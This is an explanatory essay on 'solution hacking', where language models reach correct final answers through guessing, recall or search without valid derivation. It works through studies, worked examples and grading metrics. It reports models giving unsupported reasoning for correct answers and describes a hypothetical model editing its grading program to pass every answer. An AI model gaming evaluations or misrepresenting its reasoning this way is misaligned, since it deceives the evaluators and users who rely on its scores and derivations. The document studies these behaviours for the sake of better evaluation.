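| Model | Correct answers with faulty reasoning | Share |
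|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4 of 29 | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 11 of 26 | 42.3% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48.0% |

These shares describe 2025 models on questions that the researchers chose for producing faulty solutions, so they are weak evidence about ordinary tests or newer models. The o4-mini figure may also be too high, because that model tended to write very short solutions, which made its reasoning hard to assess.

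One of the 32 questions shows how a single count can cover both kinds of fault. It asks how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab.

Claude found the right pair by trial, reported that some other values had failed, and claimed that no other pair worked. GPT-5 overlooked a possible zero denominator while simplifying, and o4-mini made a mistake substituting variables. Claude's solution is a hack, while the other two contain reasoning errors.

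A proof needs only the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. This gives 1 + 2a ≥ 2√(2a), 2 + 2b ≥ 4√b and 2a + b ≥ 2√(2ab). Multiplying the three inequalities shows that the left-hand side of the equation is at least 32ab. The two sides are equal only if 2a = 1, b = 1 and 2a = b, so the only solution is a = ½ and b = 1. Claude's trial values could not have ruled out every other pair, since there are infinitely many.

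### Answers without written reasoning

If the written reasoning doesn't lead to the answer, the answer must come from somewhere else. Mang and colleagues tested whether their small model could produce answers with no written reasoning. They made it output only a final answer and collected 64 candidates for each problem using beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each point, then checked whether the correct answer was among them.

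It was present for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. It was present for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with the other kinds of faulty reasoning.

These rates are far above chance. Sixty-four different guesses from the thousand possible AIME answers would include the right one 6.4% of the time, and blind guessing would do even worse on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas, intervals or functions. Mang and colleagues also doubt that the problems were easy, because the model solved fewer than 20% of those in competition-level sets such as AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench on a single attempt with written reasoning. They conclude that memorisation during pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, is a likely contributor. On this account, the model has seen the question with its answer, can't reconstruct the derivation,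 and gives the remembered answer when its working fails.

The evidence is consistent with that account but doesn't establish it. An answer that appears somewhere among 64 candidates is accessible to the model only in a weak sense, because the model may have no way to pick it out. Features of a question may also narrow the plausible answers even if the model has no memory of that question. Mang and colleagues argue against this by saying that the rates were comparable across benchmarks with very different kinds of answer, but the highest rate is more than twice the lowest. The difference between 83% and 63% may also rest on few cases. If it comes from the solutions in the table of six categories, which include 21 miracle steps, then 20 percentage points is about four cases. Questions with easily guessed answers could produce both more miracle steps and more hits in the probe. The paper describes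 the link with memorisation as correlational.

### A step checker as a hack detector

If hacks and reasoning errors are different things, a program that looks only for errors should be a poor detector of hacks. Ren and colleagues tested this on 226 solutions with correct answers, of which 109 were hacked and 117 clean. They gave them to a step checker modelled on ProcessBench, which looks for faulty steps and has no instructions about shortcuts. The checker found no error in 14.7% of the hacked solutions, and it flagged 53.0% of the clean ones. In whole numbers, that gives:

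| | Checker finds an error | Checker finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 93 | 16 | 109 |
| Clean | 62 | 55 | 117 |
| Total | 155 | 71 | 226 |

Ren and colleagues put the checker's precision at about 42%. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that really are hacks, and these counts give 93 out of 155, which is 60%. The same two error rates would give 42% only if about 31% of the correct solutions were hacks:

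(0.853 × 0.31) / (0.853 × 0.31 + 0.530 × 0.69) ≈ 0.42.

In this sample, 48% were. The preprint may have adjusted its stated precision to a more typical mix of solutions, but it doesn't say so alongside the figure. If it made no adjustment, the stated precision is wrong.

The checker does somewhat better than chance in both mixes. Flagging every solution would give a precision of 48% in the sample and 31% in the other mix, and the checker's precision is 11 or 12 percentage points higher in each. It flags a hacked solution 1.6 times as often as a clean one.

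The checker also catches 85% of the hacks, so the test doesn't show that hacks usually escape a search for errors. The catch rate is probably high partly because Zheng and colleagues define errors broadly. Their definition includes false calculations, invalid deductions, and unwarranted assumptions or missing justifications that affect a solution's validity. A checker that follows it should flag a solution that asserts a formula the model was supposed to derive, which is one of the most common hacks. A checker that looked only for false statements would probably miss more hacks.

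In the two off-diagonal cells, 16 hacked solutions had no error that the checker could find, and 62 clean solutions had at least one supposed error. If both sets of verdicts were accurate, these counts would prove that a solution can have either fault without the other. But step checkers make mistakes. On ProcessBench, models scored from 5.1 to 87.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions. Human experts often disagreed too. The first three all agreed on the earliest error in only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark.

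The hack labels are uncertain too. Experts labelled 300 solutions in Ren and colleagues' main validation set and confirmed 103 hacks, including some with wrong answers. That set therefore cannot have supplied all 109 hacked solutions with correct answers, and a model judge probably labelled at least some of the 109. Any hack the judge missed would be labelled clean, and a justified objection from the checker would be counted as a false flag.

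The bisection example is better evidence for the distinction than the test is, because it shows that a hack need not contain a false step. The test suggests that in practice hacks and reasoning errors overlap heavily, and that a checker for errors would wrongly flag a large share of clean solutions. To measure the overlap properly, experts would have to mark false steps and skipped abilities separately in the same set of solutions.

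### Reward hacking and tampering with the grader

Reward hacking, broadly defined, means scoring well on a proxy measure while failing the objective it stands for. Solution hacking fits this definition when the objective is reasoning and the proxy is matching the correct answer. Mang and colleagues use "reward hacking" in this broad sense and treat correct answers with faulty reasoning as a sign of it.

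But people also use "reward hacking" for more drastic cases where a model interferes with the grader itself. For example, a model that can edit the files on the computer where its test runs could change the grading program to pass every answer, then answer "5" to the equation whose solution is √2. In a solution hack, the grader still compares the answer with the reference as its designers intended, and the answer matches.

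Solution hacking and tampering with the grading program need different remedies. Locking the model out of the program prevents tampering but not bisection. Reading the solution for skipped reasoning would catch the bisection, but it would help against tampering only if the tampered program still used the result of that check. A score also remains an accurate record that the model found the answer after a solution hack, whereas tampering makes it uninformative about the answers.

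Mang and colleagues mention code that passes its tests through hard-coded outputs, a case between solution hacking and reward hacking. A function that is supposed to sort any list might contain only the stored results for the three lists in the test. As in a solution hack, the model hasn't tampered with the grader, and all three outputs are correct. But the function is defective because it fails on a fourth list, whereas a correct answer to a mathematics problem, such as √2, is still correct however the model found it.

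A solution hack does not have to be concealed. One model that Ren and colleagues audited wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed", and then proposed and checked a candidate. A solution hack also does not require a reward at the time of the test. The models in their main study answered under a neutral prompt that didn't mention hacking. Ren and colleagues conjecture that training on final answers teaches models solution hacking.

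### Contamination

Contamination means that a benchmark's problems or answers were in a model's training data. A solution hack is instead a property of a particular solution, though contamination can cause one, as when a model has memorized the answer to an AIME question and attaches it to working that doesn't lead to it. Mang and colleagues suspect that many miracle steps arise this way.

A model can also hack a problem it has never seen, for example by using bisection to solve a new equation. And a model that has seen a problem before may still derive the answer properly, so contaminated training data does not always lead to a hacked solution.

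Recall does not prove contamination either. In one physics case from Ren and colleagues, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. It got stuck on the forces, decided to "recall known fact", answered that the shape is a parabola, and then added two lines of justification. It may have learned that fact from an ordinary physics text that never mentioned the benchmark. Knowing the fact is not a fault, but the item tests whether the solver can derive the shape from the law of elasticity.

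Let m be the mass of rope between the lowest point, taken as the origin, and another point (x, y). In a rope of this kind the tension is proportional to the local stretch, so its horizontal and vertical parts are k·dx/dm and k·dy/dm for some constant k. The horizontal part is the same everywhere, so x is proportional to m. The vertical part supports the weight mg, so y is proportional to m². Therefore y is proportional to x², and the curve is a parabola.

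New problems guard against contamination but not against solution hacking, since a model can search for or guess the answer to a problem that nobody has published. An audit of the written solution guards against solution hacking but can miss contamination. If a model had memorised the derivation of the parabola and wrote it out in full, an auditor would find no false step or shortcut. To learn whether the model could derive the shape itself, a tester would have to change the problem, for instance by giving the rope a natural length greater than zero.

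## When the same technique is a legitimate method

Trying whole numbers is a doubtful way to solve a quadratic because it bypasses the algebra, but it is a standard way to solve a cubic, and few teachers would mark it down. For x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0, students learn that any whole-number root must divide 6, so they try 1, 2, 3 and 6 and their negatives. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 work, and a cubic has at most three roots, so the students know they have found them all.

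For this reason, Ren and colleagues classify a solution by the role a technique plays in it, not by the technique itself. They describe the boundary with five pairs, each contrasting a hack with a legitimate use of much the same technique.

| Technique | Hack | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Testing candidates | The solver recalls or guesses an answer and checks it against conditions that other answers might also meet | Testing is the accepted method, and the check is conclusive |
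| Using a known result | The solver asserts a formula as "known" at the step where it should be derived | The solver cites an established theorem that the item allows, and applies it correctly |
| Working through cases | The solver draws a general conclusion from a few cases | The solver covers every case or proves the general claim |
| Computing numerically | A numerical search replaces the expected derivation | The solver computes only to check a result already derived |
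| Simplifying the problem | The solver silently drops a stated condition | The solver states and justifies an approximation that the item permits |

The idea of a role fits the pair about known results best, because citing the same result can be a legitimate method in one problem and a solution hack in another. The cosine rule, c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos C, gives the third side of a triangle from two sides and the angle between them. If a problem gives sides of 5 and 8 and an angle of 60 degrees, a solver can cite the rule, work out 25 + 64 − 40 = 49, and answer 7. Another problem might ask for c² in terms of a, b and C, to test whether the solver can derive the formula. A solver who writes "by the cosine rule" there has stated the answer without deriving it.

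Suppose two solvers find the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶ by checking small cases. Both list the last digits of the first eight powers of 7, which are 7, 9, 3, 1, 7, 9, 3, 1. Since 2026 is two more than a multiple of 4, both answer 9. One assumes the pattern continues. The other explains that each last digit depends only on the one before it, so the list must repeat once 7 returns. Both use the list in the same way, but only the second solver has proved the answer.

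Ren and colleagues count testing candidates as legitimate only if the method is an accepted one and the check is conclusive. One of their examples is the method of undetermined coefficients. To find a function y that satisfies y″ + y = x², a student assumes that y has the form ax² + bx + c, substitutes it into the equation, and finds that a = 1, b = 0 and c = −2. Ren and colleagues also describe formula guessing as assuming a form and fitting its constants, but textbooks teach undetermined coefficients, and substituting x² − 2 back into the equation proves that it is a solution.

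The five pairs thus combine two standards: whether the solver established the answer, and whether the solver used the ability that the item tests. Definition 1 also combines them, since under it a hack lacks a "valid, task-appropriate derivation that independently establishes the answer". In many cases the two standards lead to the same verdict.

### The thallium salt

Ren and colleagues illustrate the boundary with two chemistry solutions that both test candidate compounds. They judge one clean and the other a hack.

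In the clean solution, the model has to identify a metal salt. It first uses the data to derive an equation relating two unknown masses, M_A = 0.7813 M_M + 12.212, and only then tries iron, with a mass of 56. It checks iron against all the conditions in the problem and uses the same equation to rule out other metals.

The model has to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. In the hacked solution, it recalls thallium sulfate, Tl₂SO₄, confirms that the compound is 81% thallium, and stops.

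The model could have derived sulfate from the percentage. A mole of thallium weighs 204.4 grams. If that is 81% of the salt, the salt weighs 204.4/0.81 = 252.3 grams, which leaves about 48 grams for everything else. Thallium commonly forms ions with a single positive charge, so a negative ion with one charge would need a mass of about 48, and one with two charges, which pairs with two thallium ions, would need about 96. Sulfate has two charges and a mass of 96.1.

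Ren and colleagues object that the model never computed the figures for two rivals, the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%). Neither is close to 81%, but other salts come much closer, so we can't conclude from these two that the omission did no harm.

| Salt | Formula | Mass of the rest per mole of thallium (g) | Share of thallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbonate | Tl₂CO₃ | 30.0 | 87.2% |
| Nitrite | TlNO₂ | 46.0 | 81.6% |
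| Hydrogen phosphate | Tl₂HPO₄ | 48.0 | 81.0% |
| Sulfate | Tl₂SO₄ | 48.0 | 81.0% |
| Nitrate | TlNO₃ | 62.0 | 76.7% |

Ren and colleagues mention neither the nitrite nor the hydrogen phosphate. If 81% is a rounded figure, the true share of thallium lies between 80.5% and 81.5%, and the rest of the salt weighs between 46.4 and 49.5 grams per mole of thallium. That range excludes the nitrite, but only by 0.4 grams. It doesn't exclude the hydrogen phosphate, because its ion weighs almost exactly as much as a sulfate ion. To tell these two apart, the solver would need another fact about the salt, such as whether its solution gives a white solid with acidified barium nitrate, as sulfates do.

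As with the salt that was 40.0% metal, a solver who starts from the data knows what other answers would fit. Here, any ion whose mass divided by its charge is close to 48 would fit.

However, starting from the data doesn't guarantee a proof. Suppose a solver derives the 48 grams, notices that sulfate fits, and stops. This solver has met one of the two standards by using the ability the item tests, turning a percentage into a constraint on the unknown ion. But unless the item contains another clue, the solution fails the other standard, because hydrogen phosphate fits equally well and the answer is no better established than the recalled one.

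### Six consecutive primes

The standards also differ in the other direction, as in Ren and colleagues' main example. The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes (primes with no other prime between them) whose product is N. The model takes the sixth root of N, about 200162.3, and infers that the primes must be close to it. It tests the odd numbers between 200130 and 200200 for primality, then multiplies runs of six primes until a product equals N.

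Ren and colleagues judge this a hack under all three of their tests. On T3, which concerns whether the reasoning proves the answer, they object that the model verified only that its candidate "matches the given product".

For this item, finding six primes that multiply to N proves the answer is correct, because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order of the factors. The model needed to rule out alternatives to the thallium salt it recalled, but here there are no alternatives to rule out.

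The search is also less crude than the word suggests. If all six primes were larger than the sixth root of N, their product would be larger than N, and if all six were smaller, it would be smaller. The primes must therefore lie on both sides of 200162.3. The range that the model searched contains only seven primes:

200131, 200153, 200159, 200171, 200177, 200183 and 200191.

Only two runs of six consecutive primes fit into this list. The run starting at 200131 averages 200162.3, and the run starting at 200153 averages 200172.3. For numbers this close together, the average and the sixth root of the product agree to within 0.001. The solver can therefore use the root to identify the run from 200131 to 200183 without multiplying anything, then confirm it with one multiplication.

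This argument establishes the answer if the model actually did the calculations. If it merely asserted that 200153 is prime, or that the product came out right, it proved nothing, and the solution fails both standards.

The remaining objection is that the model didn't use the intended ability. Ren and colleagues refer to an "intended number-theoretic derivation" but don't describe it. Any derivation would seem to require checking individual numbers near the sixth root, since no simple formula lists the primes there. If the item was meant to test whether solvers recognize that consecutive primes must cluster around the sixth root, the model did so. If it was meant to test another technique, an auditor would need to know which one before deciding that the model had bypassed it.

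The charge of solution hacking is stronger for the quadratic in the opening example. Finding both 3 and 4 by trial establishes the answer as firmly as the search established the six primes, but here it is easy to identify algebra as the ability being bypassed.

The examples so far fall into place as follows.

| Solution | Is the answer established? | Did the solver use the intended ability? |
|---|---|---|
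| Recalls thallium sulfate and checks the 81% | No | No |
| Derives the 48 grams, sees that sulfate fits and stops | No, without another clue | Yes |
| Finds the six primes by testing numbers near the root | Yes, if the calculations are real | Disputed |
| Finds both roots of the quadratic by trial | Yes | No, if the item tests algebra |
| Spots 42 as the next number in 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 | No | Yes |

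If a solution must fail all three of Ren and colleagues' tests to count as a hack, only the recalled answer of thallium sulfate clearly qualifies. But their verdict on the six primes suggests that in practice they also count solutions that prove the answer by a method they don't want.

Their instructions for discouraging hacking also contain both standards. Under what they call the necessity prompt, a correct value earns no credit unless the reasoning proves that it is the only possible answer. Their ban-list instead forbids particular techniques, such as numerical search. The primes would meet the necessity prompt's main requirement, a proof that the answer is unique, but under the same prompt, finding a value by search or enumeration doesn't count as solving the problem.

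Which standard matters depends on what the result is for. A chemist who needs to know what is in a bottle wants an established answer and has little reason to care how the solver got it. Someone who uses a benchmark to predict how a model will do on other problems needs to know which ability the model used. A single hack ratio combines failures to meet either standard, so neither person can learn exactly what they need from it.

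### Recall followed by a proof

In the hanging elastic rope problem, the model recalled that the curve is a parabola and then added two lines to justify it, which Ren and colleagues count as a hack. If the model had followed the recalled answer with a complete derivation, it would also have had a proof.

By the law of elasticity, x is proportional to the mass m of rope between the lowest point and (x, y), and y is proportional to m², so the curve is a parabola. *Some Static Properties of Slinky* (Eskandari-asl, 2018) finds the same curve for the toy spring, whose natural length is negligible, by treating it as a row of beads joined by small springs. The small springs all span the same horizontal distance, and their rises, counted from the lowest bead, are in the proportions 1, 3, 5, 7, so the heights of the beads are in the proportions 1, 4, 9, 16.

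Eskandari-asl points out that, surprisingly, the depth of the curve stays the same when students move its ends further apart, as long as they don't overstretch the spring. They can test this consequence with a Slinky.

An ordinary chain doesn't hang in a parabola. Börgers (2023), in *Hanging cables and spider threads*, goes through the standard derivation for a chain that can't stretch. The slope at any point equals the weight of the chain between that point and the lowest one, divided by the tension at the lowest point. Where the chain is steep, each centimetre of horizontal distance contains more chain and therefore more weight. This leads to the equation

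y″ = √(1 + y′²)/λ,

where λ is a constant length, and its solution is a hyperbolic cosine, the curve also known as a catenary. In the rope of zero natural length, each centimetre of horizontal distance holds the same mass however steep the rope is. The slope then increases at a constant rate, as it does in a parabola.

*Exact shape of an ideal heavy spring suspended at both ends* (2025) connects the two results. A heavy spring approaches a catenary as it becomes very stiff and a parabola as it becomes very soft. The paper also mentions the mistaken conjecture that a catenary is a parabola, which holds for the spring only in the soft limit. A solver who mistakenly believed that every hanging rope forms a parabola would get this item right.

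A proof written after recall therefore has to use the fact that the natural length is zero. If the same lines would also "prove" that an ordinary chain hangs in a parabola, they are worthless. Two lines can be enough, one for each step, even if they come after the answer. Whether the model's two lines amounted to a derivation depends on their content.

In 1938 the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, how someone comes to think of an idea, from the context of justification, the reasons for accepting it. A proof belongs to the context of justification, so a valid one remains valid whether its author reached the result by calculation, by a lucky guess or by remembering a lecture. Some of Cloitre's proofs about self-referential sequences begin with a formula already written down, and this doesn't make them any weaker.

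Examiners rely on the same distinction when they print the answer in the question. *A Level Maths* (Walker, 2024) describes the "show that" questions set by OCR, an English exam board, which give candidates a result and ask them to show that it is true. Because candidates already know the result, their explanation has to be detailed enough to cover every step. The board uses these questions to assess mathematical reasoning, even though candidates don't have to find the result themselves.

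It is also common to distrust a solution that works backwards from a known answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), an article from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), compares some AI reasoning to a student who knew the answer all along and worked backwards to justify it. The comparison suggests that such a solution deserves less trust, even if every step looks logical.

Knowing the answer makes it tempting to choose steps for where they lead. A solver who is sure the answer is a parabola may accept a weak step because it produces x², whereas a solver with no expectation would have to make each step sound. This is a reason to check the derivation more carefully, but not to reject it if every step holds.

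Knowing the answer can also remove part of what an item tests. If the item is meant to test whether solvers can find the shape of the rope, one who remembers "parabola" doesn't have to work out what kind of curve to look for. A complete proof afterwards shows that the solver can confirm the shape, which may be easier than finding it. But Ren and colleagues describe this item as a test of deriving the shape from the law of elasticity. A solver who writes out the full argument has done that, so the solution should be clean under Definition 1.

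This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the weight that Ren and colleagues give to the order of operations. In the chemistry pair, they check whether the solver analysed the data before naming a candidate, eliminated the rivals, and actually did the arithmetic on which the answer depends. Any proof requires eliminating rivals and doing the arithmetic, but it doesn't have to start from the data. Someone could recall thallium sulfate, then work out the 48 grams, search for every ion that fits, and rule out all but one. That solution would establish its answer better than one that started from the data and stopped at sulfate.

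Order is still a useful clue, because a model that names its answer early often has no argument for it, as in the thallium solution. But a strict rule about order would be easy to satisfy without changing the reasoning. A model could recall the answer in hidden reasoning, then put the data first in the solution that the auditor reads.

### Who decides what an item tests

Exam boards can settle many of these questions in advance by telling candidates what counts. Walker, in *A Level Maths*, discusses another OCR instruction, "In this question you must show detailed reasoning", which requires candidates to give a complete analytical method. They may still use a calculator to check an answer or to evaluate a function at a point, but examiners won't accept its output as evidence of a complete method. Ren and colleagues draw almost the same line for numerical computation, but exam candidates know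 the rule before they start.

The standard prompt in Ren and colleagues' main study called for a step-by-step solution with full reasoning but did not restrict the method. A model that found the six primes by testing numbers followed that instruction, so it is unfair to describe the search as breaking a rule. The audit can still be informative about which ability the model used.

Someone still has to specify what each problem tests. In one of their anti-hacking prompts, Ren and colleagues leave this to the model, which must name the principle or technique the problem is designed to test and then use it. This makes the standard explicit, but a model could name one that fits the method it would have used anyway.

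Some items test recall, and the idea of a hack doesn't apply to them. Ren and colleagues tried an early version of their audit on knowledge questions from HLE, where retrieving a fact is the intended strategy, and it flagged 75.5% of the solutions. After they adjusted the audit, it flagged a smaller share, all of them answers given without support. Even these aren't necessarily hacks. If a question asks for the year of a treaty, a solver who recalls the year has done what the question tests, even without explaining the answer.

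Ren and colleagues conclude that auditors shouldn't apply the method to subjects based on retrieval, and that they should audit mixed benchmarks such as HLE one subject at a time. This is sensible, but sorting by subject may be too coarse because items within a subject also differ. Even a single item can mix recall with reasoning. Identifying the thallium salt from its percentage requires remembering which ions exist and roughly what they weigh. Such recall is a problem only when the solver takes the conclusion from memory too.

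The rules that Ren and colleagues drew from disagreements between their audit and experts still require this judgment. One rule counts a declared estimate as clean, while another counts skipping required work as skipping even when the solver does it openly. A solver who writes "I estimate the remaining term to be negligible" could fall under either, depending on whether the item required that term. The rules also require the level of rigour to match the level of the item, so someone still has to decide what that level is.

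Even experts don't always find these decisions clear. In the set Ren and colleagues used to calibrate their audit, the experts marked some solutions as borderline. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the labels can't show how often a second expert would have disagreed.

The decision is even harder when nobody foresaw the method. In 1959, Alexander Calandra, an American professor who also designed tests, told a story about an exam question that asked how to find the height of a tall building with a barometer. The examiner expected students to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. One student proposed lowering the barometer from the roof on a long rope and measuring the rope. This method works, but it shows no knowledge of physics.

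Calandra and the examiner gave the student another chance and warned him that his answer had to show some physics. He proposed dropping the barometer from the roof, timing its fall, and calculating the height from the equation of motion. The examiner gave him almost full credit.

Timing the fall doesn't show whether the student understands air pressure, which was the original target. The examiner had to widen the target from the physics of pressure to physics in general to accept it, and did so after seeing what the student could do. Definition 1 permits this, but the verdict again depends on how broadly the ability is described. Timing the fall passes only under the broad description, and the rope method fails under both.

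Computation raises the same difficulty in research mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to a finite list of well over a thousand configurations and checked them by computer. Some mathematicians disliked the method, but today the theorem counts as proved because the list provably covers every map.

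Ren and colleagues' table would allow such a proof, since it counts covering every relevant case as clean. Their anti-hacking instruction, which they call the guardrail, is stricter and permits exhaustive search only for problems that have no analytic solution. If that condition were applied to research, the computer proof of the four-colour theorem would become a shortcut once someone discovered a short proof. But its standing as a proof can't depend on a later discovery. The short proof might change which ability an exam question about the theorem could reasonably be expected to test.

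### Whether the line is arbitrary

Given these difficulties, one could object that the boundary is arbitrary. If the same search is a hack for one item and a method for another, depending on what the item's author intended, then a hack ratio may measure the auditors' taste more than anything about the models.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, raises this worry about a similar boundary. That study of invented references counts the same wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the intended work, and as a fabrication if it points to a different real work. Naboulsi calls this part of the classification the "most exposed to the objection that it is arbitrary", and takes some reassurance from Ren and colleagues having built their boundary in the same way. But two boundaries can share a structure and both be badly drawn. Naboulsi's is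 also easier to apply, since anyone can look up which work a reference leads to, whereas often only the person who wrote a test item knows its purpose.

The best reply is that judging an act by its purpose is normal and often objective. Using a calculator is cheating in a test of mental arithmetic and routine in a physics exam. The rule against calculators isn't arbitrary just because it doesn't apply everywhere, but it would be if the examiner decided after the exam whose calculator to object to. By this reasoning, the boundary is defensible to the extent that the ability being tested is fixed before anyone reads the solutions and people who know the subject would agree on it. Benchmark authors could do much of this by adding a sentence to each item that names the ability it tests, much as OCR does with its instruction about detailed reasoning.

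The objection also doesn't apply to the standard of whether the answer is established, because that isn't a matter of taste. If two auditors disagree about whether a thallium nitrite is 81.6% metal, whether six primes multiply to N, or whether an argument about a rope uses its zero natural length, they can do the calculation.

This argument is strongest where the solver has proved the answer and the only complaint is about the method. An auditor who calls the search for the six primes a hack has to say which ability it bypassed, and the item's wording doesn't identify one. Two number theorists could reasonably disagree about whether the search is a hack. Until the item's author names the ability being tested, they are disagreeing about what the item should test, and they can't resolve that by examining the model's solution.

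## Why grading by final answer cannot detect it

Two number theorists who disagree about the search for the six primes have at least read it, but nobody reads it in final-answer grading. A program compares the six primes with the reference answer, and it would give the same mark to a flawless derivation as to a page containing only the answer. Better engineering can't fix this, because it follows from two simple premises.

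One premise is that the score depends on a solution only through its final answer, so the score is f(q, a*, â(s)) for some function f. Usually f gives 1 or 0, but the argument works for any f, including one that gives partial credit, requires an exact form, or represents the judgment of an expert who studies the answer for a week.

The other premise is that a hack and a derivation can end in the same answer. Solving x² − 7x + 12 = 0 with the quadratic formula gives 3 and 4, and so does trying whole numbers.

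If h is the hack and d the derivation, then â(h) = â(d), and so

f(q, a*, â(h)) = f(q, a*, â(d)).

Definition 1 requires a hack to have the correct answer, so any score computed from the answer alone is the same for a hack and a solution that uses the intended reasoning. Final-answer grading therefore gives every hack full marks and doesn't catch any, even by chance.

A final answer can reveal a shortcut only when it differs from the answer the intended reasoning would produce. If a problem asks for an exact root and a solver using bisection writes 1.41421, a strict grader could reject it. But if the solver recognises 1.41421 as √2 and writes √2, the same grader gives full marks.

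### Accuracy and derivation-adjusted accuracy

Ren and colleagues record two values for each solution i to describe what accuracy does not measure. Cᵢ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Hᵢ is 1 if the solution uses a shortcut at the targeted step and 0 if not. They compute four averages from these values.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Acc) | mean of Cᵢ | Share of solutions with the correct answer |
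| Hack ratio (HR) | mean of Hᵢ | Share of all solutions that use a shortcut |
| Credited-hack share (HR\|corr) | mean of Hᵢ where Cᵢ = 1 | Share of correct answers that rest on a shortcut |
| Derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA) | mean of Cᵢ(1 − Hᵢ) | Share of solutions that are both correct and clean |

HR|corr and DAA are related by DAA = Acc × (1 − HR|corr). Rearranging gives HR|corr = (Acc − DAA)/Acc, so the share of correct answers that are hacks is also the fraction of the reported score lost when hacks get no credit.

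Suppose two models each answer 100 items and get 50 right. Model A hacked 5 of its correct answers and model B hacked 20. Both also used shortcuts in some of their wrong answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 |
| Shortcuts among the correct answers | 5 | 20 |
| Shortcuts among the wrong answers | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Hack ratio | 25% | 25% |
| Credited-hack share | 10% | 40% |
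| Derivation-adjusted accuracy | 45% | 30% |

Models A and B tie on a leaderboard, although A derived 50% more answers than B. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct and derived plus the share that are correct and hacked, and final-answer grading measures only the total. From the final grades alone, any number of the 50 correct answers could be hacks, so DAA could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

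The hack ratio doesn't determine DAA either, since both models have the same ratio, but it does narrow the range. If 25 of the 100 solutions use shortcuts, at most 25 of the correct ones do, so DAA is at least 25%.

Rankings can also reverse. A third model with 40 correct answers, 2 of them hacked, would score ten points below B on accuracy but eight points above it on DAA.

A longer test wouldn't help, because it would only make the accuracy estimate more precise. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 items and half a point with 10,000. DAA could still be anywhere from zero to the accuracy.

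Grading repeated attempts by final answer doesn't detect solution hacking either. Mang and colleagues let the small model they had trained on final answers try the AIME 2024 problems many times. The share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising with the number of attempts. The share with at least one correct answer whose reasoning also passed a check was much lower, and it seemed to level off at around 64 attempts.

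### Users who need only the answer

Skipping the reasoning doesn't matter to people who need only the answer. *About FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes a collection of open problems that working mathematicians proposed and that had resisted serious attempts to solve them. Epoch AI includes a problem only if a program can verify a solution, so nobody has to read a proof. A model that finds a solution by brute search has still added to mathematical knowledge, so its method isn't a hack.

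A model's benchmark accuracy indicates roughly how often it will correctly answer similar questions in the same format and with the same tools. A hack counts as a success by this measure because its answer is correct.

A correct final answer is weak evidence of how a solver will do on questions where the shortcut isn't available. For example, the solver who tries whole numbers fails when 11 replaces 12 in the quadratic, because the solutions are no longer whole numbers. To predict that failure, you would need to know either the solver's method or how the solver does on equations without whole-number solutions.

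Accuracy also doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. On a benchmark, a wrong guess loses a mark because the grader has a reference answer, but a user who asks a new question usually doesn't have one. If the model is right half the time, the user needs a way to tell which answers are correct. The user can check a derivation line by line, but can't do that with a formula the model merely states as known.

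Epoch AI avoids this difficulty by choosing problems whose answers are easy to check, but many problems aren't like that. Anyone can measure a round trip through 1,038 points, but that doesn't show it is the longest possible. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which compares the quality of proofs by language models, calls solutions that reach a final answer without a complete proof "of limited value to the mathematical community".

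### Answers that are hard to guess

Benchmark designers can make lucky guesses rare by choosing problems with many possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Blind guessing on 100 such problems would yield an average of 0.1 correct answers, so luck could not explain a score of 50.

The protection depends on the rule for matching answers. Under Ren and colleagues' 5% rule, someone who answered 950 to every question would be right whenever the reference was between 905 and 999. That covers 95 of the 1,000 possible answers, or almost one in ten. (The real AIME requires an exact match.)

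Even with exact matching, a large answer space only prevents blind guessing. A model that remembers an answer doesn't have to choose among 1,000 numbers, and Mang and colleagues' small model could often produce the correct answer among its candidates without any written reasoning. A large answer space also doesn't stop a model that can search and check its results. The six primes have 36 digits in total, too many to guess by chance, but the model had only 35 odd numbers to test and could tell by multiplying when to stop.

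Whether search works therefore depends on how many candidates a solver has to try and how easily it can check each one. Ren and colleagues found some sign of this in hack ratios, which ran from 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark among the hardest in their study, to 42% on HLE's mathematics questions. They suggest that whole numbers and the names of substances are easier to search for than formulas. They are right to call the pattern suggestive and not causal, since the two benchmarks also differ in subject and in who wrote the problems.

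The most deliberate attempt to prevent guessing is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred research-level problems that over 60 mathematicians helped create. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes the problems as "guessproof". Each answer is a large number or a complicated mathematical object, and the chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics should be below 1%. Reviewers check this, and also check that shortcuts and pattern matching generally can't replace understanding. The problems were new and unpublished, so a model is less likely to recall the answers.

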